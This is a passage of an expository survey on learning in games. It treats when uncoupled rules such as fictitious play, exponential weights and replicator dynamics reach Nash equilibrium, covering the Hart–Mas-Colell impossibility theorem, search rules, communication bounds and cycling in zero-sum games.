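# When learning leads to Nash equilibrium: results since the early impossibility theorems

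## Games, learning rules and what it means to converge

Learning in games is the branch of game theory that studies how players adjust their behaviour, usually by some simple rule, as they play the same game repeatedly. Its benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, but his proof gives no reason to expect that players will reach one. Economists want such a reason because they use equilibrium to predict what firms and bidders do. The question also matters to engineers, because the programs that beat the best humans at Go and poker learned largely by playing against themselves.

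For which games and learning rules does this kind of adjustment lead players to a Nash equilibrium? When it does, do the strategies they use converge to it, or only the average of those strategies over time?

### Games and equilibria

A normal-form game consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. All players choose at once. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. Players draw their actions independently and evaluate strategies by expected payoff. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player.

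Two small games illustrate most of what follows. In matching pennies, the row player wins if the two coins match and the column player wins if they differ. In the coordination game, taken from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), the players earn something only if they choose the same action, and both prefer matching on A. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

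| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

| Coordination game | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's payoff vector lists the expected payoff of each of its actions given the other players' current strategies. The row player chooses its first action (Heads or A) with probability p, and the column player does so with probability q. In matching pennies, the row player's payoff vector is (2q − 1, 1 − 2q) and the column player's is (1 − 2p, 2p − 1). In the coordination game, they are (3q, 1 − q) and (3p, 1 − p). A player's payoff vector does not depend on its own strategy, which has large consequences for stability.

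At a Nash equilibrium, every player puts probability only on the largest entries of its payoff vector. If each player has just one largest entry, the equilibrium is strict, and therefore pure. In the coordination game, (A, A) and (B, B) are both strict. If every player gives every action positive probability, the equilibrium is completely mixed, and the entries within each payoff vector must be equal. Matching pennies has a single equilibrium, which is completely mixed, at p = q = ½. The coordination game also has a completely mixed equilibrium, where 3q = 1 − q, so q = ¼, and by symmetry p = ¼. Both players earn ¾ there, less than at either strict equilibrium.

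In a zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In a potential game, there is a single function φ of the action profile such that whenever one player switches action alone, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as φ does. The coordination game is a potential game, with φ equal to the common payoff. Matching pennies has no such function. If play starts at (Heads, Heads) and the losing player switches each time, play returns to (Heads, Heads) after four switches. Each switch raises the switcher's payoff by 2, so φ would have to be 8 higher at the same profile, which is impossible.

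In a polymatrix game, players are connected in a network, and each linked pair plays a two-player game. Each player uses the same strategy against all its neighbours, and its payoff is the sum of its payoffs from those games. For example, three people play a polymatrix game if each pair plays matching pennies and each person shows the same coin to both opponents.

### The standard rules

In round t, a player has payoff vector v_t and mixed strategy x_t. U_t(a) is the total payoff that action a would have earned over rounds 1 to t. The step size η > 0 sets how strongly the player reacts.

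Gradient play moves the strategy in the direction of the payoff vector and then returns to the nearest probability distribution, an operation written Π:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + η v_t)

Exponential weights (or multiplicative weights) gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its cumulative payoff:

x_{t+1}(a) = exp(η U_t(a)) / Σ_b exp(η U_t(b))

Equivalently, the player multiplies each current probability by exp(η v_t(a)) and rescales. Both formulas are close to a larger family, follow-the-regularised-leader. Here the player picks the strategy that would have done best so far, minus a convex penalty h, the regulariser, which discourages it from rushing to one action:

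x_{t+1} = the x that maximises η⟨U_t, x⟩ − h(x)

The angle brackets denote the average of the totals U_t weighted by x. With h(x) = Σ_a x(a) log x(a), the formula reduces to exponential weights. With h(x) = ½ Σ_a x(a)², it gives the distribution nearest to η U_t, which agrees with gradient play started from the uniform distribution as long as every action keeps positive probability. The two methods differ once an action's probability reaches zero. Gradient play does not carry forward the losses that action then accumulates, but follow-the-regularised-leader keeps adding them up, so the action's later payoffs must make up the whole deficit before it is played again.

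Replicator dynamics is what exponential weights becomes as the step size shrinks to nothing and time runs continuously:

dx(a)/dt = x(a) · (v(a) − ⟨x, v⟩)

Under replicator dynamics, an action gains probability when its payoff exceeds the player's current average. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, study the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family in continuous time, which gives replicator dynamics when the penalty is logarithmic.

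In fictitious play, each player looks at how often the others have chosen each action so far and plays a best reply to those frequencies. With two players, this means choosing the action with the highest total U_t(a), which is follow-the-regularised-leader without the penalty.

One round of matching pennies shows how the rules differ. Suppose the row player plays Heads with probability p = 0.6, the column player plays Heads with probability q = 0.7, and the step size is η = 0.5. The row player's payoff vector is (0.4, −0.4), so gradient play raises p to 0.8 and exponential weights raises it to about 0.69. Under fictitious play, if 0.7 is the column player's past frequency of Heads, the row player plays Heads with certainty. The column player, who wins when the coins differ, has payoff vector (−0.2, 0.2), so q falls to 0.6 under gradient play and to about 0.66 under exponential weights.

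### Regret, and what it buys

A player's regret after T rounds is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight:

Reg(T) = max_a U_T(a) − Σ_t ⟨x_t, v_t⟩

A rule is no-regret if Reg(T)/T tends to zero or below, whatever the other players do. Exponential weights is one such rule. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and k actions, Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, bounds its regret per round by 2√(ln k / T), with a step size suited to T. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.017. No deterministic rule is no-regret, including fictitious play, because an adversary who can predict the next action can give it a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. After T rounds, the player has earned nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least T/2.

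In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret brings the averages close to equilibrium, and the proof takes a few lines. Let u(x, y) be the row player's payoff, so that the column player gets −u(x, y), and let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average strategies over T rounds. Because u is linear in each argument, the row player's best fixed action would have earned T · max_x u(x, ȳ). The column player's best would have held the row player's total to T · min_y u(x̄, y). So

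Reg_row(T) = T · max_x u(x, ȳ) − Σ_t u(x_t, y_t)

Reg_col(T) = Σ_t u(x_t, y_t) − T · min_y u(x̄, y)

The two players' summed regrets, divided by T, equal max_x u(x, ȳ) − min_y u(x̄, y), because the sums over actual play cancel. This difference is the duality gap of the average strategies, the total that the two players could gain by deviating from (x̄, ȳ), and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove the same identity for zero-sum polymatrix games in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*.

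Without the zero-sum condition, the sums no longer cancel and the conclusion fails. Suppose that in the coordination game the players choose (A, A) in odd rounds and (B, B) in even ones. Each earns an average of 2 per round. Always playing A would have earned 1.5 and always playing B 0.5, so both players have negative regret. But the average strategies, p = q = ½, are not an equilibrium. Against an even mix, A earns 1.5 and B earns 0.5, so both players would gain by moving to A. The no-regret condition permits this sequence, though no particular learning rule need generate it.

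No regret does guarantee a coarse correlated equilibrium in every game. This is a joint distribution over action profiles, from which a mediator draws a profile and tells each player its part. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would do better by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to one fixed action. Hartline's proof has the mediator pick one past round at random and recommend what the players did in it. The condition that no player gains by opting out then consists of the same inequalities as the condition that no player has positive regret.

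Having no regret is a weak guarantee. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) adapts an example from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk with four actions, A, B, C and D. B's payoff is always exactly ⅓ lower than A's, and D's is ⅓ lower than C's. If the players play (B, B) half the time and (D, D) the other half, each earns ⅔ on average, while the best fixed action would have earned ½. Both players therefore have negative regret even though they play only strictly dominated actions.

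The guarantee is stronger in two-player zero-sum games, because each player's marginal distribution in a coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium strategy. Hartline equates coarse correlated and Nash equilibria in these games, but the joint distribution need not be a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán shows that a mediator in rock-paper-scissors who recommends the same random action to both players produces a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though a player told to play Rock should switch to Paper.

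### What "converges" can mean

Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from the word "converges".

Average convergence means that the time average of the strategies approaches equilibrium, while last-iterate convergence means that the strategies being played approach it. Garrido-Merchán ran fictitious play on matching pennies for 20,000 rounds, and each player's frequency of Heads came to 0.5025, close to the equilibrium value of 0.5. But both players chose a pure action in every round, and an opponent who predicted that action would have won for certain. The average is enough for computing an equilibrium, but predicting what players will do next requires the last iterate, which cycles under many no-regret rules in zero-sum games.

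Cai and colleagues require last-iterate convergence rates to hold in every round, because a guarantee for the final round alone is easy to fake. Players can run any no-regret rule for T − 1 rounds and then play the average of their earlier strategies in round T.

Convergence may also be local or hold from every starting point. An equilibrium is stable if play that begins nearby stays nearby, and attracting if play that begins nearby converges to it. Under gradient play in the coordination game, play that starts at p = q = 0.3 converges to (A, A), and play that starts at p = q = 0.2 converges to (B, B). Both strict equilibria are stable and attracting, but neither is reached from every starting point. In a game with several equilibria, convergence from every starting point can only mean that each path converges to one of them.

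Results also depend on whether time is continuous or discrete. A continuous-time rule idealises small steps and makes the learner look better than it would in discrete time. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that a follow-the-regularised-leader player's total regret stays below a constant forever in continuous time, whereas in discrete time the worst case grows like √T. A path that circles an equilibrium in continuous time can spiral away from it in discrete time.

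The formulas above assume that the player sees its full payoff vector, including the payoffs of actions it did not take. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the payoff of the action it took. The player then usually estimates the full vector by dividing the observed payoff by the probability of the action taken and entering zero for every other action. For example, a payoff of 1 from an action with probability 0.2 is entered as 5. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy when probabilities are small, so bandit rules usually force some exploration. Noisy observation of the full payoff vector is an intermediate case.

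### Uncoupled rules

A learning rule is uncoupled if it does not use the other players' payoff functions. All the rules above are uncoupled, since each player needs only its own payoffs and the others' behaviour. Without some restriction of this kind the question would be trivial, because players who knew the whole game could compute an equilibrium privately and play it from the first round.

The restriction is most severe at completely mixed equilibria. In the coordination game, the row player's ¼ makes the column player indifferent, so it depends on the column player's payoffs. The row player is also indifferent there and has no reason of its own to play ¼. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) ask what would move the row player to exactly that mix if it cannot see the column player's payoffs. In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell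 proved that no uncoupled rule of a natural kind reaches equilibrium in every game, and *Survival of the strictest* (2021) applies their theorem to no-regret learners.

Toonsi and Shamma also distinguish rules by memory. Replicator dynamics is a standard-order rule, meaning its only state is the player's own mixed strategy. A higher-order rule has extra internal variables, such as a running estimate of past payoffs.

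### Two tools: eigenvalues and Lyapunov functions

Proofs about where play goes rely mostly on two techniques, one of which is linearisation, used to study play close to an equilibrium. For small deviations z from a rest point, the dynamics are approximately dz/dt = Jz for some matrix J, and the solutions combine terms of the form exp(λt), one for each eigenvalue λ of J. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, every small deviation dies out and the equilibrium is locally stable. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable. If the largest real part is exactly zero, the linear approximation does not determine whether the equilibrium is stable.

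In matching pennies, with a = p − ½ and b = q − ½, continuous-time gradient play follows da/dt = 2b and db/dt = −2a. The eigenvalues are ±2i, so the motion is a pure rotation. With discrete steps of size η, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + 4η²) each round, which exceeds 1 for any η > 0. At η = 0.05 the factor is about 1.005, and after 200 rounds the players are 2.7 times as far from equilibrium as at the start.

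Near the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, the same calculation with deviations from ¼ gives da/dt = 2b and db/dt = 2a. The eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so the equilibrium is unstable. Near (A, A), a small probability of B decays at rate 3 under replicator dynamics.

In both mixed cases the eigenvalues add up to zero because a player's payoff vector does not depend on its own strategy. The diagonal blocks of J therefore vanish at a completely mixed equilibrium, and the sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero. The eigenvalues then cannot all have negative real parts. Toonsi and Shamma conclude that replicator dynamics is never locally exponentially stable at a completely mixed equilibrium, in any finite game.

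A Lyapunov function can settle behaviour far from equilibrium too. It is a quantity that falls along every path until the path reaches its target, so play can never return to where it was. Potential games come with one ready-made, namely −φ. In the coordination game the expected potential is φ = 3pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and under replicator dynamics

dφ/dt = p(1 − p)(4q − 1)² + q(1 − q)(4p − 1)²

Neither term can be negative. As long as both players use both actions, φ rises except at the mixed equilibrium, so every such path converges to an equilibrium. Matching pennies has no potential function. The obvious substitute is relative entropy, which measures distance from equilibrium, but it stays constant under replicator dynamics.

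## The early results, 1964 to 2016: no uncoupled rule works in every game, and search is slow

In matching pennies, players who use fictitious play keep changing their actions, but their average play settles. Lloyd Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) describes a game in which average play does not settle either. Two players have three actions each, and every round ends in one of three outcomes. The row player ranks them A > B > C and the column player ranks them B > A > C. The payoffs below are one choice that fits these rankings: (2, 1) for A, (1, 2) for B and (0, 0) for C.

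| Shapley's game | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The row player wants to match the column player, who wants to stay one step ahead on the circle 1 → 3 → 2 → 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each of the three actions with equal probability, and each earns 1. Van Strien and Sparrow (2011) study a family of games with this structure in *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games*.

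Suppose play starts at (1, 1). The column player would do better with action 3 and, after enough rounds, switches to it. The row player follows to 3, the column player moves on to 2, and play goes round (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2), (2, 1) and back to the start. A player switches only once the latest rounds outweigh the whole record before them, so the runs keep getting longer. With these payoffs the length of the nth run is, up to rounding,

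L_n = 2L_{n−1} + L_{n−2} + L_{n−3}

and each run lasts about 2.55 times as long as the one before. The share of rounds in which a player has used a given action therefore swings between about 2% and 85% for ever, and never settles at a third. The players do not suffer for it. In every round of the cycle one of them earns 2 and the other 1, which is more in total than they earn at equilibrium.

### The 2003 theorem

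Later results of this kind, such as Crawford's in 1985 and Jordan's in 1993, concerned rules under which players move roughly towards higher payoffs. They left open whether some less greedy rule would do better. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, ruled out much of that possibility. They required only that the rule be uncoupled, not that the players behave sensibly.

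Their theorem covers rules of the form

dx_i/dt = F_i(x; u_i)

where x lists every player's current mixed strategy and u_i is player i's own payoff function. F_i may use all of u_i and everyone's current strategies in any way at all. It may not use chance, a clock, or any record of the past beyond x, so these are deterministic standard-order rules in continuous time. If F_i could also depend on the other players' payoffs, the rule dx/dt = x* − x, where x* is the equilibrium, would converge from every starting point.

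Hart and Mas-Colell consider only families of games that each have exactly one equilibrium, the most favourable case for a learner. They call a rule Nash-convergent on a family if, in every game of the family, the equilibrium is a rest point and every path converges to it. They also require F to be continuously differentiable, and every eigenvalue of its Jacobian matrix J at the equilibrium to have a negative real part. They prove that there is a game Γ₀ such that no uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent on any family containing all the games in a neighbourhood of Γ₀, however small the neighbourhood.

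### The proof, on a game of three players

One suitable Γ₀ is a game that Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players are arranged in a circle, and each has two actions and wants to mismatch the next player. Player i earns a_i for playing its first action while the next player plays its second, 1 for playing its second action while the next player plays its first, and 0 if the two match. In Jordan's game every a_i equals 1, and the family consists of the games in which every a_i is close to 1.

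Three players in a circle, choosing between two actions, cannot all differ from the next, so there is no pure equilibrium. Nor can just one player be pure, because the player before it would then have a single best reply and be pure too, and so on round the circle. Everyone must therefore mix, and so everyone must be indifferent. With x_i for the probability of player i's first action, player i is indifferent when a_i(1 − x_{i+1}) = x_{i+1}, that is, when

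x_{i+1} = a_i / (1 + a_i)

As in the coordination game, each player's equilibrium mix depends on someone else's payoffs, here those of the previous player.

Take Jordan's game, where everyone mixes evenly, and raise a_3 to 1.1. Only player 3's payoffs change, and only player 1's equilibrium mix moves, from 0.5 to about 0.524. If the rule works in the new game, player 1 must be at rest at 0.524 when the others are at ½. But player 1 has the same payoffs as before and sees the same strategies, so it must also be at rest there in Jordan's game. The same goes for every value that a_3 could produce, which gives

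F_1(y, ½, ½; u_1) = 0 for every y near ½.

Player 1's rule is zero along a line through the equilibrium, so its derivative with respect to player 1's own strategy is zero. The same holds for players 2 and 3. The diagonal of J is therefore zero, so its trace is zero and its eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts. Hence the rule is not Nash-convergent.

For replicator dynamics, the trace was zero because a player's payoff vector does not depend on its own strategy. Here the rule may depend on the player's own strategy to any degree, but that dependence must vanish for the rule to converge in neighbouring games too. For example, the rule dx_i/dt = ½ − x_i, which ignores payoffs, converges to the equilibrium in Jordan's game. It fails in the game with a_3 = 1.1 because it moves player 1 from the equilibrium value of 0.524 to 0.5.

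A zero trace still permits eigenvalues that all lie on the imaginary axis, with real parts exactly zero. The definition of Nash convergence excludes this case outright, but the game nearly excludes it by itself. Changing a_2 as well as a_3 moves player 3's equilibrium mix and again leaves player 1's payoffs alone. F_1 therefore vanishes whenever player 2 is at ½ and the other two are anywhere nearby, so that player 1 cannot react to player 3 either. Each player can react only to the next one, which leaves

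J = [0 c 0; 0 0 d; e 0 0], with eigenvalues satisfying λ³ = cde.

If cde is not zero, its three cube roots lie 120° apart on a circle, and at least one has a positive real part. Under gradient play, for example, c = d = e = −1 and the eigenvalues are −1 and ½ ± 0.87i, so play spirals outwards and its distance from equilibrium doubles about every 1.4 units of time. If cde is zero, all three eigenvalues are zero and the linearisation doesn't determine whether the equilibrium is stable. In this game, the assumption on eigenvalues therefore excludes only rules with cde = 0. A theorem proved in 2023 uses topology instead of eigenvalues.

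Hart and Mas-Colell give a second example to show that mixing is not essential. Two players each choose a point in a disc. Near the centre, each wants to stand at twice the other's position, and further out the targets rotate so that the centre remains the only equilibrium. That equilibrium is strict, yet no uncoupled rule of their class is Nash-convergent on the games around it. A one-dimensional sketch shows why. If each player moves towards its best reply, then dx_1/dt = 2x_2 − x_1 and dx_2/dt = 2x_1 − x_2, so the sum x_1 + x_2 grows exponentially. (On a line, the doubling would create further equilibria, which is why the example needs a disc.)

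### What the theorem leaves open

The proof depends on changing one player's payoffs while keeping the others' fixed. This is impossible in two-player zero-sum games, and two-player potential games also link the players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that restricting play to such a family gives each player some information about the other's payoffs, and uncoupled rules do converge in these families. The proof also assumes that x is the whole state, so it does not cover rules with extra memory.

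Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in every game. These differ from the coarse correlated equilibria of the previous section in that no player gains by deviating even after hearing its recommendation. Hart and Mas-Colell half-jokingly propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", which says that there must be some coordination in either the equilibrium concept or the rule that leads to it. Players randomise independently in a Nash equilibrium, so by this law the coordination has to come from the rule.

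In November 2026 Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, extended the 2003 argument to three players whose strategies are states of a quantum bit. In this setting a 3 × 3 block of the Jacobian is zero for each player. They also found four two-player games for which a memoryless rule that uses only physically possible operations and keeps all four equilibria fixed can never change the player's strategy.

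### Searching with chance and memory

Players can also try action profiles at random until they reach an equilibrium, then stop. But no player can recognise an equilibrium alone, because each can check only whether its own action is a best reply to the others' actions. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, worked out how much memory the players need to overcome this problem. Play now proceeds in rounds, and everyone sees everyone's actions. A rule has R-recall if it depends only on the actions of the last R rounds.

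Recall of one round is not enough, even for pure equilibria. In one two-player game with three actions each, the first two actions give matching pennies with payoffs 1 and 0. If exactly one player chooses the third action, that player earns 0 and the other earns 1. If both choose it, both earn 1, and this is the only pure equilibrium. A player who is best-replying must repeat its action, since for all it knows the current profile is the game's only pure equilibrium. While both players use their first two actions, the one earning 1 repeats its action, so at most one of them can move to the third action. The other then earns 1 and is best-replying, so it repeats its action, and the two never reach the equilibrium.

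Recall of two rounds is enough for every game that has a pure equilibrium. The rule runs as follows:

1. Each player checks whether the whole profile of actions was the same in the last two rounds.
2. If it was, and the player's own action is a best reply to the others', the player repeats it.
3. In every other case, the player picks one of its actions at random, all with equal probability.

Once a pure equilibrium has occurred twice in a row, every player passes the test in step 2 and play stays there forever. If a profile that is not an equilibrium occurs twice in a row, at least one player fails the test and may break the repetition. From any state, play has a positive chance of reaching a repeated equilibrium within three rounds, so it eventually reaches one with probability one. Repetition serves as a shared signal for all players to test the same profile at the same time.

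In the coordination game, players who start from a mismatch take ten rounds on average to play the same equilibrium twice in a row. Half of random profiles are equilibria, but each has a one in four chance of recurring in the next round. With ten players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, the players must hit one profile out of 1,024 twice in a row, which takes roughly a million rounds.

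This is much more search than adaptation. A dissatisfied player randomises without favouring better actions, and a player who is doing well also randomises unless the last two rounds happen to agree. Payoffs are used only to decide when to stop. Hart and Mas-Colell make the same point and name "exhaustive experimentation" as the key ingredient. The result fails under even the mild requirement that players never choose their currently worst action. In Jordan's game each player has only two actions, so this requirement forces them to play best replies, which do not converge.

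For mixed equilibria, the players look for repeated blocks of rounds instead of repeated profiles. When a block of K rounds has occurred twice, each player treats the frequencies in it as mixed strategies and continues the pattern if its own frequencies are close to a best reply. This brings every player's long-run frequencies close to an equilibrium, but the players' actions can be correlated. In matching pennies, they may alternate between (Heads, Heads) and (Tails, Tails). Both then play Heads half the time, as at equilibrium, but the row player wins every round. Hart and Mas-Colell fix this by having each player repeat its last action at random times, which shifts the two patterns relative to each other.

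Even then only the frequencies converge. No rule with finite recall can bring the players' strategies in each round close to equilibrium in every game. The proof resembles the 2003 one. Suppose a game's only equilibrium is completely mixed. A second game keeps player 1's payoffs but gives every other player a dominant action, chosen so that the only equilibrium is pure. Long runs of that pure profile will recur in both games. After such a run, player 1 should mix in the first game and play its pure action in the second, but the rule must prescribe the same strategy in both because player 1 has the same payoffs and recalls the same play. Players with finite memory can avoid this problem if they are free to choose what to store, because they can store the frequencies they have agreed on and stop updating.

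### Players who see only their own payoffs

These rules require players to watch one another. Foster and Young had already proposed one in 2003, in which each player holds a hypothesis about the opponent's mix, tests it against the record of play, and draws a new one at random when it fails. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) removed the need to observe the opponent. Each player has a set of hats, each holding tickets with actions written on them. With two actions and ten tickets per hat, there are eleven different hats, from all Heads to all Tails.

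During a "day" of many rounds, the player draws each action from the current hat. Occasionally a telephone call distracts the player, who then picks an action uniformly at random. At the end of the day, the player compares the average payoff from the hat with the average payoff of each action during calls. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player picks a new hat by a method that gives every hat some chance of being picked. Otherwise the player keeps the current hat.

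Foster and Young prove that in any finite two-player game, with suitable settings, the players' behaviour at every sufficiently late time is, with probability at least 1 − ε, an ε-equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than ε by deviating. The players do not know when they have reached one and may leave it, but the proof shows that they take much longer to leave than to arrive. Germano and Lugosi, in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing* (2007), modify the rule so that the mixed strategies themselves converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one, in almost all finite games with any number of players. Hart and Mas-Colell note that no rule that stays the same over time and has finite recall or memory can produce exact convergence of this kind.

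*Learning by Trial and Error* (Young 2008) gives a rule that uses no statistics. A content player mostly repeats its usual action, experiments rarely, and keeps an experiment only if it raises its payoff. If its payoff falls although it did not experiment, the player waits a round, and if the payoff stays down it becomes discontent and tries actions at random until it becomes content again. In games that have a pure equilibrium and in which no group of players is cut off from influencing the rest, play is at a pure equilibrium at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time if the experimentation rate is small enough. This is because a single experiment can move players away from a profile that is not an equilibrium, while leaving an equilibrium takes two experiments at nearly the same time. If experiments have probability 0.001, the probabilities of these events are of the order of one in a thousand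 and one in a million.

The fraction 1 − ε is hard to improve on. *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Yakov Babichenko, 2012) proves that when players see only their own actions and payoffs, no single rule with finite memory leads to pure equilibria in almost all the games that have them. But such rules can lead to approximate equilibria.

Memory matters more than randomness. In *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics*, Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014) compared rules with and without randomness in games that have a pure equilibrium. A randomised rule that recalls one round works in every game of a given size only when there are two players and one of them has just two actions. If best replies are always unique, it works only for two-player games of any size and for three-player games in which one player has two actions. Without randomness, recalling one round is not enough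 for games of any size, but recalling three rounds always is.

The deterministic rule with three rounds of recall is plainly a search through all the action profiles. The players agree in advance on a circular list of them. They play a profile twice to nominate it, then each plays a best reply to it. If anyone changes action, they go on to the next profile on the list. Each profile takes at most three rounds, so ten players with two actions each need about 3,000 rounds at worst, and each additional player doubles that number.

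### How many rounds any uncoupled rule needs

*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) showed that every uncoupled rule, not just these, is slow in some games. The proof relies on an observation by Conitzer and Sandholm (2004). Under an uncoupled rule, each player starts out knowing only its own payoffs, and the others can learn about them only from its actions. Repeated play is therefore a form of communication in which a player with N actions sends at most log₂ N bits per round. If finding an equilibrium requires many bits of communication, it takes many rounds.

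For a small enough constant ε, Babichenko and Rubinstein prove two lower bounds:

- In two-player games with N actions each, the players need at least N^c rounds to reach an ε-equilibrium, for some constant c > 0.
- In games with n players and two actions each, they need a number of rounds that grows exponentially in n, even if a small fraction of the players may do as they please.

Earlier bounds, including those of Hart and Mansour in 2010, covered only pure and exact equilibria. They did not rule out reaching approximate equilibria quickly, and most of the search rules reach only approximate equilibria when the equilibria are mixed. The new bounds hold for randomised rules and for rules that are not adaptive in any ordinary sense, such as one where players use their first thousand actions to send their payoffs in code.

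The proof constructs a game in which finding an approximate equilibrium means finding the end of a line in a network. The network has exponentially many points, and one or two lines run through it. An end is hard to find by inspecting points one at a time. The proof then splits the information about each point between two players. Alice holds long strings of bits, and Bob holds the positions at which to read them. Because finding an end takes many inspections, a known theorem implies that the players must exchange many bits to find one. Next, the proof uses the lines to define a continuous function f whose approximate fixed points all lie at the ends of lines. In the game, Alice wants to choose a point x close to Bob's point y, and Bob wants y to be close to f(x). At an approximate equilibrium, x is nearly a fixed point, so the players have found an end. Since neither player alone knows f,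 the payoffs also reward them for announcing the right pieces of information.

Finding a Nash equilibrium takes more communication than checking one. Once someone proposes an approximate equilibrium with a short description, the players can check it by exchanging a constant number of bits. Correlated equilibria also take less communication to find. With a fixed number of actions, n players can find an exact one with a number of bits polynomial in n. Communication also depends on ε. For ε of about 0.382, two players can find an approximate Nash equilibrium with a number of bits that grows only as a power of log N.

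The polynomial bound rules out only very fast convergence, because two players with N actions each could always describe their whole payoff tables, of N² entries. The exponential bound is much more severe, but it concerns games in which each player's payoff table has 2^n entries. In an n-player polymatrix game with two actions each, a player's payoffs fit into at most n − 1 tables of four numbers. The players could announce them all in a number of rounds roughly proportional to n, so the exponential bound does not apply.

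## 2014 to 2021: no-regret learning is found to cycle in zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games had long looked like the exception to these difficulties. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, analysed exponential weights and obtained a simple proof of von Neumann's minmax theorem and a method for approximately solving such games. The duality gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the players' regrets divided by the number of rounds, so the regret bound from the first section also bounds the gap. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and 1,000 actions each, the gap falls below 0.1 within about 11,000 rounds. Researchers commonly described this as "converging to equilibrium". From 2014 on, a series of papers found that the strategies played in each round, unlike their averages, circle the equilibrium or move away from it.

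### One lap in matching pennies

Let p and q be the row and column players' probabilities of Heads. Heads earns the row player 2(2q − 1) more than Tails, and it earns the column player 2(1 − 2p) more. Replicator dynamics is therefore

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

dq/dt = 2q(1 − q)(1 − 2p)

The derivative of ln[p(1 − p)] with respect to p is (1 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)), and the same holds for q, so

d/dt ln[p(1 − p)] = 2(1 − 2p)(2q − 1)

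d/dt ln[q(1 − q)] = 2(1 − 2q)(1 − 2p)

The two right-hand sides add up to zero, so ln[p(1 − p)] + ln[q(1 − q)] is constant, and therefore the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) is too. The product is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/16. For each smaller positive value, the points where the product takes that value form a closed loop around the equilibrium.

Suppose play starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, where the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) is 0.0504, and it stays at that value. Whenever q is ½, p(1 − p) must equal 0.2016, so p is either 0.28 or 0.72. Both players' probabilities of Heads swing between these two values forever. When the row player is at 0.72, an opponent who plays Tails earns 0.44 per round on average.

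The averages still agree with Freund and Schapire's result. The log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) change at rate 2(2q − 1) and return to their starting value after one lap, so 2q − 1 averages zero over the lap and q averages ½. By the same argument, p also averages ½.

### Why play returns in larger games

Piliouras and Shamma extended this result in 2014. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, states their theorem for zero-sum polymatrix games that have a completely mixed equilibrium x*. Under replicator dynamics, the quantity

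H = −Σ_i Σ_a x_i*(a) ln x_i(a)

stays constant. It equals the relative entropy between the equilibrium and current play, up to a constant. In matching pennies, it is −½ times the sum of logarithms above.

With two players, H is constant because the changes in the two players' parts of it sum to zero. Player i's part changes at rate ⟨x_i, v_i⟩ − ⟨x_i*, v_i⟩, which is the player's current payoff minus what its equilibrium strategy would earn. The current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. The equilibrium strategies' payoffs also cancel. A completely mixed equilibrium strategy leaves the opponent indifferent among all its actions, so it earns the same whatever the opponent does, which is the value of the game for the row player and its negative for the column player. Since H is constant, player i's probability of playing action a never falls below exp(−H/x_i*(a)), so play stays away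 from the boundary.

In games with more actions, a constant H does not alone show that play returns to where it was. In rock-paper-scissors, the two players have four free probabilities between them, so fixing H still leaves a three-dimensional surface on which play can move. Mertikopoulos and colleagues closed this gap for every follow-the-regularised-leader rule in continuous time. They describe the state by the differences between the cumulative payoffs of each player's actions, which determine that player's strategy. These differences change at a rate that depends only on the other players' strategies, so the Jacobian has a zero diagonal everywhere, not only at equilibrium, and a set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves.

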